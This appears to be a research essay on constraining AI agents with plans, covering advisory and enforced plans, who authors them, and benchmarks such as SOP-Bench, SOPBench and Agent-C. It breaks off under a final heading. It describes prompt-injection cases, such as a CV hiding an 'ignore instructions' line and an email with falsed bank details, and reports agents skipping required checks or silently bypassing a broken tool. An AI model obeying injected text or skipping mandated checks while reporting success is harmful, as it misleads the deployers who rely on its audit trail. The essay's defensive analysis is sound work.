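# Who writes the plan an AI agent is held to, and whether that author can be trusted

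## What it means to hold an agent to a plan

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is software that the model calls by writing its name and some arguments, such as a mailbox search, a bank transfer or a command on a computer. A surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model for the next step, until the model signals that the task is finished. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. That one request leads to several tool calls, and nobody decides beforehand which emails the agent will open.

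Each such action, together with its arguments, is a tool call. The sequence of tool calls and results in one run is a trajectory. Two runs of the same request can produce different trajectories, because the model picks each step after reading the result of the last one. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it is also why agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for restricting agents, mentions a web-browsing agent that met a "not found" message during a search and, with no attacker involved, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

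Attackers make the problem worse. Much of what an agent reads is untrusted data, meaning content that someone other than the user or the organisation running the agent could have written, such as a web page or an incoming email. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in untrusted data and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Database software can keep commands separate from data, but a language model only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, so David C thinks developers may never fully eliminate the weakness. The post recommends putting more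 effort into safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, whatever text it receives. In October 2026, Mascellino reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human users.

Telling an agent to ignore every instruction it comes across would not work either. An agent asked to summarise one entry in a software team's issue tracker may find that the entry depends on another, and sensibly summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a prompt injection works by the same mechanism. They distinguish the two by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but add that the source is hard to establish in current agents.

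### Advisory and enforced plans

One response is to settle in advance what the agent may do. A plan is any statement of which sequences of tool calls are acceptable for a task. It may be a checklist in English, a flow chart, a program or a formal rule. Each of these divides the possible trajectories into those it admits and those it does not, though a checklist does so only roughly. It therefore makes sense to treat a plan as the set of trajectories it admits. Tiffany and colleagues define their target in the same way, as an ideal policy that would admit every appropriate trajectory for the user's task and deny all others.

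A plan can be advisory or enforced. An advisory plan is text that the agent receives with its task but is not forced to follow. With an enforced plan, software outside the agent refuses or withholds any action that is not in the plan. Claude Code, a coding agent, supports both. Users can write standing instructions in a file that the model reads at the start of every session. Anthropic, the developer, describes the file's contents as "context, not enforced configuration", and if two instructions conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. Users can also install a hook, a small program that runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call, and can block the call regardless of what the model has decided. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) lists conditions under which the model can break a written rule it usually follows: a long session, an ambiguous situation, or a prompt injection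 in a file it opens for the task. The company recommends hooks and permissions for anything that absolutely must not happen.

Enforcement also has limits. Some hooks pass the decision back to a model, so the check always runs but its verdict depends on the model's judgement. Software that vets tool calls can block an agent's actions but can't make it act. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that if a prompt injection persuades an agent using their system to give up on its task, there is no unauthorised call for the software to block.

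### Two ways for a plan to be wrong

A plan can be too permissive, too rigid, or both. Let A be the set of trajectories appropriate for a task, and P the set the plan allows. The plan is too permissive if it allows trajectories that the task does not warrant, which are those in P but not in A (P minus A). It is too rigid if it excludes trajectories that would properly complete the task, which are those in A but not in P (A minus P).

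A small example, adapted from one that Tiffany and colleagues use, makes it possible to count. A user tells an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. The agent has three tools: it can list transactions (L), look up a contact (C) and send money (S). Suppose that every run lasts exactly three steps. There are then 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sequences. Suppose also that three of them are appropriate:

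- LCS: the agent finds the incoming payment, looks up the sender's details and pays.
- CLS: it does the same with the lookup first.
- LLS: it goes through two pages of transactions, finds the account number there and pays.

The simplest plan is an allowlist, a list of tools that the agent may use in any order. An allowlist of all three tools allows all 27 sequences, of which 24 are unwarranted. Eight of the 24 never send money, seven send it more than once, and another eight send it once but before the last step. The last is CCS, which sends money without checking the transactions. Dropping the contact lookup from the list leaves two tools and eight sequences, but seven of those are still unwarranted, and two of the three good sequences are no longer allowed.

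At the other extreme, a fixed plan allows only LCS. It admits no unwarranted sequence, but it also excludes CLS and LLS, so an agent that needs a second page of transactions can't fetch it.

A rule can do better than either. "Send once, last, after at least one listing" admits LCS, CLS and LLS and no other sequence.

| Plan | Admitted (P) | Unwarranted (P minus A) | Appropriate but excluded (A minus P) |
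|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of L, C and S | 27 | 24 | 0 |
| Allowlist of L and S | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Fixed plan LCS | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Send once, last, after at least one listing | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Software enforces such a rule by checking, before each call, whether the calls so far plus the proposed one form the beginning of an admitted sequence. At the start it would allow L or C and refuse S. After C it would allow only L, since CLS is the only admitted sequence that begins with C.

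The counts do not measure danger, since CCC, which looks up a contact three times, and SSS, which makes three payments, each add one to the total. The two errors also have different consequences. A plan that is too permissive does no harm until the agent errs or someone attacks it, whereas a plan that is too rigid fails on every legitimate run that needs an excluded path. Finally, the set A was given. One could argue that LSL, in which the agent pays and then lists the transactions again to confirm, is good practice, and whoever writes the plan has to decide whether to allow it.

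The rule in the last row looks perfect only because the example has so far ignored arguments. Say the listing shows that Maria sent $40 on Tuesday. The sequence LCS could end with $40 going to Maria or with $4,000 going to a stranger, and a rule about order allows both. Tiffany and colleagues therefore argue that the plan must refer to what the agent has observed. Their version for this task requires the agent to list transactions first, and then lets it send money only to a sender and in an amount that appear in the past week's records. The software must check payee and amount as a pair. If it checks them separately, a stranger who sent one cent last week is a valid payee, $40 is a valid amount, and a $40 payment to the stranger goes through.

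Computer security researchers distinguish two properties. Control-flow integrity means that the agent executes only actions in the approved plan. Data-flow integrity means that untrusted data cannot change the arguments of those actions, or the choices made within the plan, to anything the user did not authorise. If an injected instruction leads the agent to run LCS and pay the stranger, it violates data-flow integrity but not control-flow integrity.

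### Who writes the plan

The plan author is the person, organisation or model whose text becomes the plan. It may be the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its procedures), the developer of the agent's software, or the user who makes the request. It may be a planner, a model that writes the plan for another model or an ordinary program (the executor) to carry out. A third party may also get text into the plan, with or without permission.

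A plan often has several authors. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes instructions from a company's IT department, the project team and the individual user, as well as notes the model writes for its own later sessions. In *Trident* (2026), a design for securing agents, an administrator writes a root policy that covers every task, and a model narrows it to a ceiling for the task at hand. The user can confirm amendments that go beyond the ceiling but not beyond the root policy.

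Whether to trust a plan's author depends on whether the author has enough information to tell what the task requires, and on who can influence what the author writes. Someone sending emails today can't influence rules that an administrator wrote last year, but the administrator wrote them without knowing what the user would ask for this afternoon. A model that writes the plan after reading the user's inbox may have all the information it needs, but the inbox may also contain an attacker's instructions.

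The developer of a phone app builds it for a fixed set of purposes and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an agent that receives the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The right plan would allow the agent only to open that issue and write in its comment box, and no one could have written that plan before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions have to change again, and by then the agent may have untrusted text in its context.

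Some requests specify even less. In the main example in *Trident*, a manager has forwarded a caterer's email with an invoice and some pending requests, and the user tells the agent to do what the email asks and pay from the team account. The list of tasks is inside the email, which may also contain an injected line saying that the caterer's bank details have changed. An agent that must fix its plan before opening the email will not be misled by the false bank details, but it cannot finish the job. *Trident* describes any fixed policy written before execution as "either too wide or too narrow" for this task. The refund is easier because that request already implies the order of the steps and where the payee's name will come from, so an author can write a tight rule early and leave blanks for the software to fill in.

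Tiffany and colleagues write that "an adversary-controlled policy is equivalent to no policy at all". The model that writes their policies is therefore given only the user's request and the tools' documentation, and nothing that the agent reads during the task. *Trident* defines a trusted input strictly, as a value that "no attacker byte can influence", which rules out indirect influence as well. For example, if the policy-writing model received the agent's requests for further permissions, an attacker's email could shape those requests, and through them the policy, even though the policy-writing model never received the email itself.

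Treating tool documentation as safe is risky. Christodorescu and colleagues count tool descriptions among the instructions that agents bring in from outside, and a third party may well have written them. Tiffany and colleagues deal with this by assuming that tools behave as documented, which seems reasonable for a bank's own payment tool but much less so for an add-on from a public marketplace. Shielding the plan's author also does not guarantee a good plan. The system Tiffany and colleagues describe will produce a broad policy from a vague request, and will let the agent delete the wrong file if the user named it. Shielding the author also does not help if an attacker alters the stored plan afterwards.

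The two requirements conflict because the information that would improve a plan is often in data that an attacker can write. An author who waits and reads more will know more but also be more exposed to attack. Trusted records sometimes resolve this conflict. For the caterer's invoice, *Trident* takes the account number from the company's own vendor file, so a false email can at most change which of the three vendors on file is selected. No trusted record contains the amount, however, so the plan can only cap it, at $5,000 in the example. An attacker who controls the email can still influence any sum below that.

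### Plans in working systems

The available evidence suggests that organisations running agents for real users mostly hold them to plans. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents between April and November 2025. Fourteen were in full production and six in final pilots. In 16 of the 20, practitioners had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. One system for insurance claims always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, and the agent has freedom only within each step. Only one of the 20 agents could explore without constraints. It migrates software code, works only in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment), and has its changes tested before they leave the sandbox.

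The teams' main reasons were control and reliability. A predefined workflow lets human experts check the work at known points, and many teams were adapting a business process that already existed. They said they limit the number of steps an agent takes before a person intervenes because of the complexity of the problems, the unpredictability of the model's planning, and delay. In a parallel survey, practitioners reported how many steps their deployed agents ran before human intervention, and 68% of those agents ran for at most ten.

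The interviewed teams put the quality and correctness of outputs ahead of security. They kept agents within bounds largely through prompts and a limited set of tools, which amounts to an advisory plan combined with an allowlist. Systems facing outside customers were stricter, with fixed action sequences and mandatory human approval at critical steps. The figure of 16 in 20 is therefore good evidence that practitioners find plans useful, but weak evidence of how well those plans would hold up against a prompt injection.

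It is not an estimate of how common plans are, either, and Pan and colleagues caution against reading their results as fixed prevalence figures. They started with teams in their own professional networks at large technology companies and widened the sample from there, and companies' policies determined which teams could take part. Most of the teams were in the Americas. Models have also improved a great deal since the interviews, which might have led some teams to loosen their workflows. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a smaller and more recent study of 12 companies, gives little sign of that. Four of the companies assigned agents bounded tasks such as code review or log analysis, and people or automated tests checked the output before it went further. None of the four described an agent completing a whole stage of the development pipeline by itself.

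## A company's written procedure, given whole or one step at a time

Companies wrote standard operating procedures (SOPs) long before they had AI agents. An SOP sets out an organisation's steps for a recurring task, such as registering a patient or checking a new business customer. A deployer that gives its SOP to an agent becomes the author of the agent's plan. It is a fairly safe author, because it usually wrote the SOP well before the agent opens any untrusted data. It also knows its own rules, though the SOP may leave out things its staff already know.

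Amazon Science's *SOP-Bench*, an article that introduces a benchmark of the same name, gives an example from a patient intake procedure. Steps four and six both require staff to verify the patient's insurance, with no explanation of how to do it or why they must do it twice. Anyone who has worked at an intake desk knows that the first check confirms coverage with the insurer and the second confirms that the clinic's own system holds the right details, but an agent has to guess.

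### SOP-Bench

SOP-Bench tests how well agents carry out procedures of this kind. (SOPBench is a separate benchmark that, according to *CXBench* (2026), also checks whether each action was permissible.) The account of who wrote SOP-Bench's procedures has changed. In the first version of their paper, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 generated each SOP from a one-line task and a short outline, under human oversight. In *SOP-Bench*, the version presented in August 2026, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026) credit domain experts with the first drafts and the same model with refining them. The ten procedures in both versions have exactly the same lengths, so their texts probably changed little. It seems safest to treat them as joint work by experts and a model, not as documents that any company uses.

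The 2026 paper reports 2,411 tasks in 12 business domains, including healthcare, finance, logistics and content moderation. Each procedure comes with 3 to 26 mock tools, which look up results that the model generated in advance and the experts checked. The designers also deliberately added clutter, such as redundant detail, vague instructions and decoy tools. When Nandi and colleagues removed 20 decoys from the video annotation procedure and left the six useful tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 20.8% to 37%. Allowing an agent only the tools it needs can therefore make it more accurate as well as safer.

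Software scores the agent by comparing its final output with a stored answer. If an agent marks 90 of 100 tasks as complete and gets 63 of those right, its execution completion rate is 90%, its conditional success rate is 63/90 = 70%, and its task success rate is 63%. None of these rates depends on how the agent reached its answers. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found in *MENTOR* that the benchmark's evaluator accepts some incorrect runs because it does not check the relevant tool arguments.

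Scores have risen quickly. In 2025 the two simple agent designs that Nandi and colleagues tried averaged 27% and 48%. In the 2026 paper the best average was 72.4%, for Claude 4 Opus, and the best score on a single procedure ranged from 58% on business verification to 100% on patient intake. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports newer results from April, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% with two agent programs and 85% with a third, and MiniMax M2.7 scored 90% and 95%. All five figures are multiples of five, which suggests a small sample of tasks. A perfect score on the full benchmark would be a bad sign, because one of its tools contradicts the answer key in 41% of cases.

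### The same text, delivered two ways

An agent is usually given an SOP by putting the whole text in its prompt. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) compared this with having a server release one step at a time. Schabert works at Amazon Web Services and Peters at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. They ran 15,475 trials on 13 SOP-Bench domains with four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ministral 3 8B is small, while DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 are much more capable, and the study ranks Kimi highest. Each model attempted each task once under each condition.

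Both conditions used the same rewritten procedures. Their wording follows RFC 2119, a 1997 document that defined words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY for use in internet standards. Schabert and Peters found that inserting these keywords alone made almost no difference. They also had to name the exact tool and parameters for each step, state the decision thresholds and spell out the edge cases.

Take the procedure for classifying dangerous goods, and suppose that one step requires a tool that calculates a score from the product's safety data sheet. With the whole procedure in the prompt, a run goes like this:

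1. The model receives the full text as standing instructions, followed by the details of one shipment.
2. It works out which step comes first, picks a tool, fills in the arguments and reads the result.
3. It decides what to do next. It can look ahead, change the order or return to an earlier step.
4. It writes its classification between markers, where the scoring software finds it.

No software checks whether the safety-sheet tool ran, so the model can infer an answer from the shipment details and skip straight to the last step.

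With step-by-step release, the standing instructions contain only the procedure's name, a ban on improvising and an order to call a tool named run_sop first. The run then goes as follows:

1. The model calls run_sop, and the server returns the first step and nothing else.
2. The model calls the tool that the step names and reads the result.
3. It reports back with a structured record of what it did and concluded.
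4. The server releases the next step, and the cycle repeats until the procedure ends and the model gives its answer.

The plan in the first arrangement is purely advisory. In the second, which Schabert and Peters call "enforced", the server enforces only the pace. It withholds later instructions until the model reports that it has finished the current step, and it relies on that report. Ministral still reached a few correct answers without calling most of the expected tools, which it could not have done if the server had compelled every call. Tool results enter the model's context in both arrangements, so neither keeps untrusted data away from the model. Schabert and Peters did not test prompt injection.

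### Right answers without the procedure

To separate correct answers from correct answers reached by following the SOP, Schabert and Peters introduce "grounded" success. Let N be the set of tools that a task is expected to need, and C the set of tools that the agent called. Coverage is the share of expected tools that the agent used:

coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|

A run is adherent if coverage is at least 0.5. Grounded accuracy is the share of all runs that are both adherent and correct. Raw accuracy also counts correct answers from runs that were not adherent, which Schabert and Peters call ungrounded. If a procedure requires eight tools, a run in which the agent calls only three of them and answers correctly counts toward raw accuracy but not grounded accuracy.

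The main results cover 12 domains, because video annotation has too many branches for the threshold to work.

| Model | Adherent runs, whole text → one step at a time | Grounded accuracy, whole text → one step at a time | Change in raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points (within noise) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
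| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

When the prompt contained the whole procedure, agents reached the correct answer without following it in 2.1% to 4.5% of all trials. Giving them one step at a time cut that to between 0.2% and 0.3%.

The results in the know-your-business domain were much worse than those averages. In this domain, the agent uses a series of verification tools to vet a company that wants to become a customer. Between 31% and 49% of the correct answers came from runs that bypassed the procedure. The counts below are out of 90 tasks per model.

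| Model | Correct with whole text | Of these, ungrounded | Correct one step at a time | Of these, ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

All four models gave fewer correct answers once the server controlled the pace. Kimi replaced about half of the shortcut answers it lost with answers backed by some checks. DeepSeek replaced none, and its total fell by more than half. Whether that is a loss depends on what the deployer needs. A company that only wants to predict the right label would prefer the 73 correct answers, but a bank that must show it checked each customer can't use 36 of them and can't tell from the answers which 36.

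Only the small model, Ministral, clearly improved in grounded accuracy, by 6.5 points. About two-thirds of that gain came from answers that were already right but were now supported by tool calls. Schabert and Peters think Ministral could carry out each step but struggled to reconstruct the sequence from a long document. The capable models could mostly do that unaided, so they gained an audit trail but lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of raw accuracy. Every model also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much to run, because it reread the growing conversation at each step. Kimi went from about 2 cents and 37 seconds per trial to 4 cents and 81 seconds. Prompt caching, which the study did not use, would reduce the extra cost.

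The wording of the procedure seems to matter more than whether it is given whole or one step at a time, at least for DeepSeek. In a preliminary study on 12 domains, the model's grounded accuracy was 60.6% with the original SOPs and 78.4% with clearer, rewritten ones. When the rewritten text was released step by step, accuracy was 77.8%. The rewriting also raised the share of correct answers that were ungrounded from 0.3% to 5.1%, because explicit thresholds make it easier to infer the answer without calling the tools.

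### How far to trust the adherence figures

Calling half the expected tools is a low threshold. In the eight-tool example, an agent could omit four checks and still count as having followed the procedure. The measure also does not cover the order of the calls, their arguments or whether the agent used the results, so an agent that looked up the wrong company in every database would still count as adherent.

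The direction of the result is the same for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. At a threshold of 1.0, which requires a run to include every expected tool, it reverses for two models. GLM's adherence falls from 87% with the whole text to 84% with step-by-step release, and Kimi's falls from 89% to 83%. With step-by-step release, these models may skip the whole procedure less often but leave out single steps more often, or the list of expected tools may be wrong for some tasks. SOP-Bench doesn't record which tools each task requires, and Schabert and Peters could not determine which explanation is right. Each way of giving the procedure looked worse when they derived the list from correct runs with the other. They conclude that the fall in ungrounded answers is robust for Ministral but depends on the measure for the three larger models.

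Part of the effect also follows from the design. A model that can't see the later steps has little chance to jump to the end, so a fall in skipped procedures is close to what the server was built to produce. The models could have answered at any time, though, so the fact that they followed the steps is still informative. The step-by-step condition also gave the model shorter instructions and added some advice at each step, such as how to treat an empty tool result. To separate these influences, Schabert and Peters suggest a further experiment in which the model receives one step at a time but can ask for any step.

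Predictability improved less than adherence did. Ministral used an average of 20 different tool sequences per domain when given the whole text, and more when given one step at a time. The larger models used fewer sequences when given one step at a time. GLM went from six different routes through the dangerous-goods procedure to one.

The effect of step-by-step release also varied widely by domain. It raised grounded accuracy by an average of 39.8 points in traffic spoofing detection, where adherence had been poor, but lowered it by 21.6 points in video classification and 14.0 in the harder of two procedures for detecting referral abuse. Both procedures branch heavily, and Schabert and Peters attribute the losses to the model's inability to look ahead, which in the terms used earlier means the plan had become too rigid. The video figure may exaggerate the harm, because for that domain and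 customer service they took the expected tools from correct runs in which the model had the whole text. Without those two domains, step-by-step release raises grounded accuracy by 8.8 points for Ministral and 5.0 for DeepSeek, and barely changes it for GLM and Kimi.

### When the procedure itself is wrong

An agent that sees only the current step can't compare it with the rest of the procedure, so it will faithfully carry out a badly written step. This happened in pilot runs of the customer service domain, where steps 9 and 10 contained the rules for marking a case as resolved or escalated, and the test for escalation came first. Models given one step at a time matched a case to "escalated" before considering whether it was resolved. They were 14 points less accurate than models given the whole text, which could weigh the two outcomes together.

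The step records made the fault easy to find. Each one showed what the model had done and concluded at that step, and the errors clustered at the faulty steps. Schabert and Peters gave the records to another AI agent, which took under a minute to move the test for "resolved" to the front, and the gap shrank to 4 points. With the whole text in the prompt, the same defect would have appeared only as scattered wrong answers, and someone would have had to read hundreds of conversations to explain them. A deployer would presumably want to approve such a repair, since it changes which customers get escalated and makes a model one of the plan's authors.

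This comparison is somewhat unfair. Schabert and Peters corrected the procedures using only the step records, not the whole-text conversations. They also found the faults on the same tasks they later used for the evaluation. The corrected texts may therefore favor step-by-step release and suit these tasks better than they would suit new ones.

A second fault was in a mock tool. The warehouse inspection procedure requires the agent to check a package's barcode and act on the result, but the tool decides whether the barcode matches by testing whether the purchase order number is even. Its result contradicts the answer key in 62 of 150 test cases, so an agent that followed the procedure perfectly could score at most 88 out of 150, or 58.7%. In the preliminary study, DeepSeek scored 45% when it worked step by step and 57% when it had the whole text. It got the higher score by ignoring the tool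 and reading a barcode field in the task data.

Schabert and Peters excluded the domain and treat the higher score as evidence that accuracy can mislead. Their reading is fair, but the case also supports giving the model freedom, because the same freedom that let it depart from its instructions in the know-your-business domain let it work around a broken tool here. However, it did so silently, so a company relying on it would have had better answers without knowing that its barcode checker was faulty. Schabert and Peters compare this with research on human workers, in which strict checklists made work more consistent but left people less able to catch mistakes in the checklist.

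Omissions are harder to find than contradictions, because there is no record of a rule that nobody wrote. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) gives a small example with three procedures, for expense approval, hiring and copy editing, each only 21 to 44 lines long. Software converted the deployer's procedures into instructions for an agent, and a developer then wrote part of the final plan by adding domain rules, edge cases and implementation details that the originals lacked.

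### Procedures written as program code

A deployer can hold an agent to a procedure more strictly by writing the procedure as an ordinary program that calls a model only where it needs one. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Alibaba. One of its programs diagnoses servers that run out of memory. The code chooses every step, including which measurements to take and in what order, and the model only explains the likely cause and suggests a remedy.

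The program can also stop the procedure when a required condition isn't met. Capturing the contents of a server's memory briefly freezes the server, so engineers should first take it out of service. Before Qiu and colleagues added a check for this, about six incidents per quarter involved a capture on a server that was still handling users' requests, and afterwards none did. An SOP released one step at a time could state the same rule, but the model would only have to report that it had complied.

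Qiu and colleagues also tested the approach on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents draw up itineraries under many constraints. With the same underlying model, their program produced a fully valid plan 35.6% of the time, against 18.0% for ATLAS, a system of cooperating agents from Google. Because their program had the benchmark's rules built in, Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 tasks with those rules written into the other agents' prompts. Their program scored 37.2 and ATLAS 24.5, which suggests that enforcing rules works better than only stating them.

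The size of that benefit is uncertain because some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports 11 violations of common-sense rules in 1,000 tasks, which could affect at most 11 plans, yet only 54% of the plans satisfied all of those rules. Code also enforces only the rules written into it, and the program did slightly worse than ATLAS on requirements that users stated themselves, such as a budget, which its code covered less thoroughly.

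Writing the code takes modest effort. Qiu and colleagues report the lengths of three programs, which range from 87 to 332 lines. A model helped people draft 53 workflows, and more than 90% passed a basic test within five rounds of revision. Some of the rest failed because the business rules contradicted each other. The rules' owner had to resolve the conflict before anyone could express them as a program, whereas the contradictory rules could have gone into a prompt unchanged.

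The approach suits tasks whose steps someone can list in advance. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the program solved 17 of 30 tasks, while an ordinary agent solved 13. Both failed at growing plants and at working out how traits are inherited, where the right next step depends on the results of earlier ones.

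## Rules about the order of actions, checked before each action

A deployer can constrain the agent less than a fixed program does by writing conditions, such as "verify the customer's identity before opening the account record", and letting the agent take any route that meets them. The rule that did best in the refund example, "send once, last, after at least one listing", was a condition like this. As with an SOP, the deployer still writes the rules, and does so before the agent reads any untrusted data.

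### SOPBench: rules the agent only reads

SOPBench measures how well agents keep such rules when the rules are only text in the prompt. Li, Huang and colleagues described the first version in *AgentOrca* (March 2025). It had 663 tasks in five domains: banking, a motor vehicle department, a library, healthcare and an online market. The June version, renamed *SOPBench* (2025), has more than 900 test cases in seven domains, with 167 tools.

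Each task centres on one action that a customer wants, such as booking a driving test. The procedure attaches conditions to that action, and each condition has a tool that checks it. Some actions have a single condition. Others have several that must all be met. To book the test, for example, the customer must be at least 16 and have passed the knowledge test. Sometimes any one condition is enough, as when the customer can give either a password or a social security number. Conditions can also come in a fixed order. Before renewing an insurance policy, the agent must confirm that the customer has a registered vehicle, then that the vehicle has insurance. Checks can have preconditions of their own. The procedure therefore forms a directed graph whose nodes are actions and whose arrows show which checks must come before which actions.

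The agent receives the rules in English. A separate program holds the same rules as code and passes a run only if all of the following are true:

1. The conditions for the customer's request really held whenever the agent carried it out.
2. The final database matches the one the program itself would have produced.
3. The agent made the required checks before it acted.

The last test catches agents that get the right result by luck. If an agent books a driving test for a 30-year-old without looking up the customer's age, the database ends up in the right state, but the agent has skipped a check. The designers create tasks by varying which conditions hold. Three conditions give eight combinations, and the agent should make the booking only when all three hold. An agent that always does what the customer asks would fail the other seven tasks.

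These were the pass rates in March 2025. The last three models reason at length before answering, and Li and colleagues ran them only on healthcare because they were expensive to run.

| Model | All five domains | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.7% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.4% | 18.5% |
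| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.0% | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.1% | 25.4% |
| o1 | not run | 91.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | not run | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not run | 54.7% |

When simulated customers tried to talk the agent out of a rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's healthcare score fell to 25%.

Those models are now old, but newer scores are not dramatically better. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, December 2026) included SOPBench tasks in a large comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 61.7% of them and GPT-5.6-sol passed 69.9%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones, because the benchmark has grown since March 2025 and Jin and colleagues held some tasks back for training. The newest models may well do better. Still, o1's 91.5% suggests that at least the healthcare tasks were mostly solvable in early 2025.

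Jin and colleagues describe a failure that helps explain why the scores have stayed low. Qwen3.5-9B made a payment even though its precondition had failed, and the payment tool raised no error. Software that reports errors back to the model and lets it retry could not catch this mistake, and such software produced no average gain on this benchmark. With error reporting switched on, adding a "skill" (a reusable set of written instructions) that told the model to make the missing check raised Qwen's score from 52.6% to 65.9%.

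Agents can also reach the right outcome while breaking the rules. In the banking tasks of *CXBench*, seven models together got the outcome right in 94.3% of runs, but got both the outcome and the process right in only 5.7%. One insurance rule requires the agent to read the policy summary before it checks whether the person reporting a claim has authority to do so. Across all domains, 466 runs had a correct outcome but a faulty process, and agents broke this rule in 47 of them.

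### Agent-C: rules that software checks

SOPBench's program grades the agent, but similar code could stand between the agent and its tools. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a system called Agent-C that works this way. The deployer writes rules in a small language with five basic forms:

- *Before*: if the agent calls tool A, it must already have called tool B. For example, it must open a file before reading it.
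- *After*: if the agent calls A, it must later call B. For example, it must close any file it opens.
- *Seq*: the run must contain A followed by B.
- *Forall*: every call to A must meet a condition, such as never deleting a certain folder.
- *Exists*: the run must contain at least one call to A that meets a condition.

Rules can combine these forms with "and", "or" and "not". They can also refer to the arguments of a call, the results of earlier calls and facts in the deployer's records, such as who placed an order. They can therefore express more than SOPBench's graph and cover part of data-flow integrity as well as control flow.

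Agent-C translates each rule into a logical formula about positions in the trajectory. A shop's rule that the agent must identify a customer before opening an order becomes, slightly simplified:

for every step t: if step t is get_order_details(o), then there is an earlier step s such that step s is find_user_id_by_email(e) and result(s) = owner(o)

As in the refund example, Agent-C allows a proposed call only if the trajectory so far, followed by that call, can be extended to a complete trajectory that satisfies all the rules. It checks this with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver can check a *Before* rule by looking at earlier calls, but for an *After* rule it must consider possible future calls, since an agent that has just opened a file can still close it later.

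Here is the shop's rule applied to four proposed calls. The customer, Sofia Li, comes from one of the test cases, but the run is made up. Order A is hers, and order B belongs to someone else.

| Proposed call | Calls already made | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open order A | None | Refused, because the agent has not identified anyone |
| 2. Find user by Sofia's email | None | Allowed, and the tool returns her user ID |
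| 3. Open order A | The lookup | Allowed, because the ID matches the owner of A |
| 4. Open order B | The lookup, order A | Refused, because the ID does not match the owner of B |

A rule that mentioned only tool names would have allowed the fourth call. Kamath and colleagues saw an agent make the error in the first call under a different safeguard, DynaGuard. The agent opened the order immediately and disclosed its details.

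A refused call never runs or enters the trajectory, and Agent-C has the model try again. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can rewind to the start of the faulty call and steer the model away from repeating it. This requires probabilities that companies selling access to closed models don't reveal, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again from the beginning. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C records an error message in place of the call, and the model reads the message at its next step. Rewinding worked better in the retail tests, where Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of tasks with it and 36.5% with fresh prompts, although the model kept every rule with both methods.

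### What the guarantee covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trajectory complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C lets through. They also prove that every run that ends with the status "safe" satisfies all the rules.

The second result does not cover runs that end with the status "error". A run ends this way when the model stops before taking a required action, such as closing a file. Agent-C can only flag the problem.

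The solver may also allow an action that can end safely only if a later result is favorable. Suppose an agent that freezes an account must later unfreeze it, which requires a manager's approval. Agent-C would allow the freeze because it is logically possible that the manager will approve. If the manager then refuses, the agent can neither unfreeze the account nor finish safely. Anand and colleagues try to handle such uncertainty in their own system, MENTOR, by treating the run as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment determines the results.

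The proofs assume that the functions reading the deployer's records are correct and that no other process changes those records in the meantime. The second assumption might not hold in a busy shop with several agents and human staff. Contradictory rules are easier to notice, because no trajectory satisfies them and Agent-C would refuse every call.

### Compliance and task success

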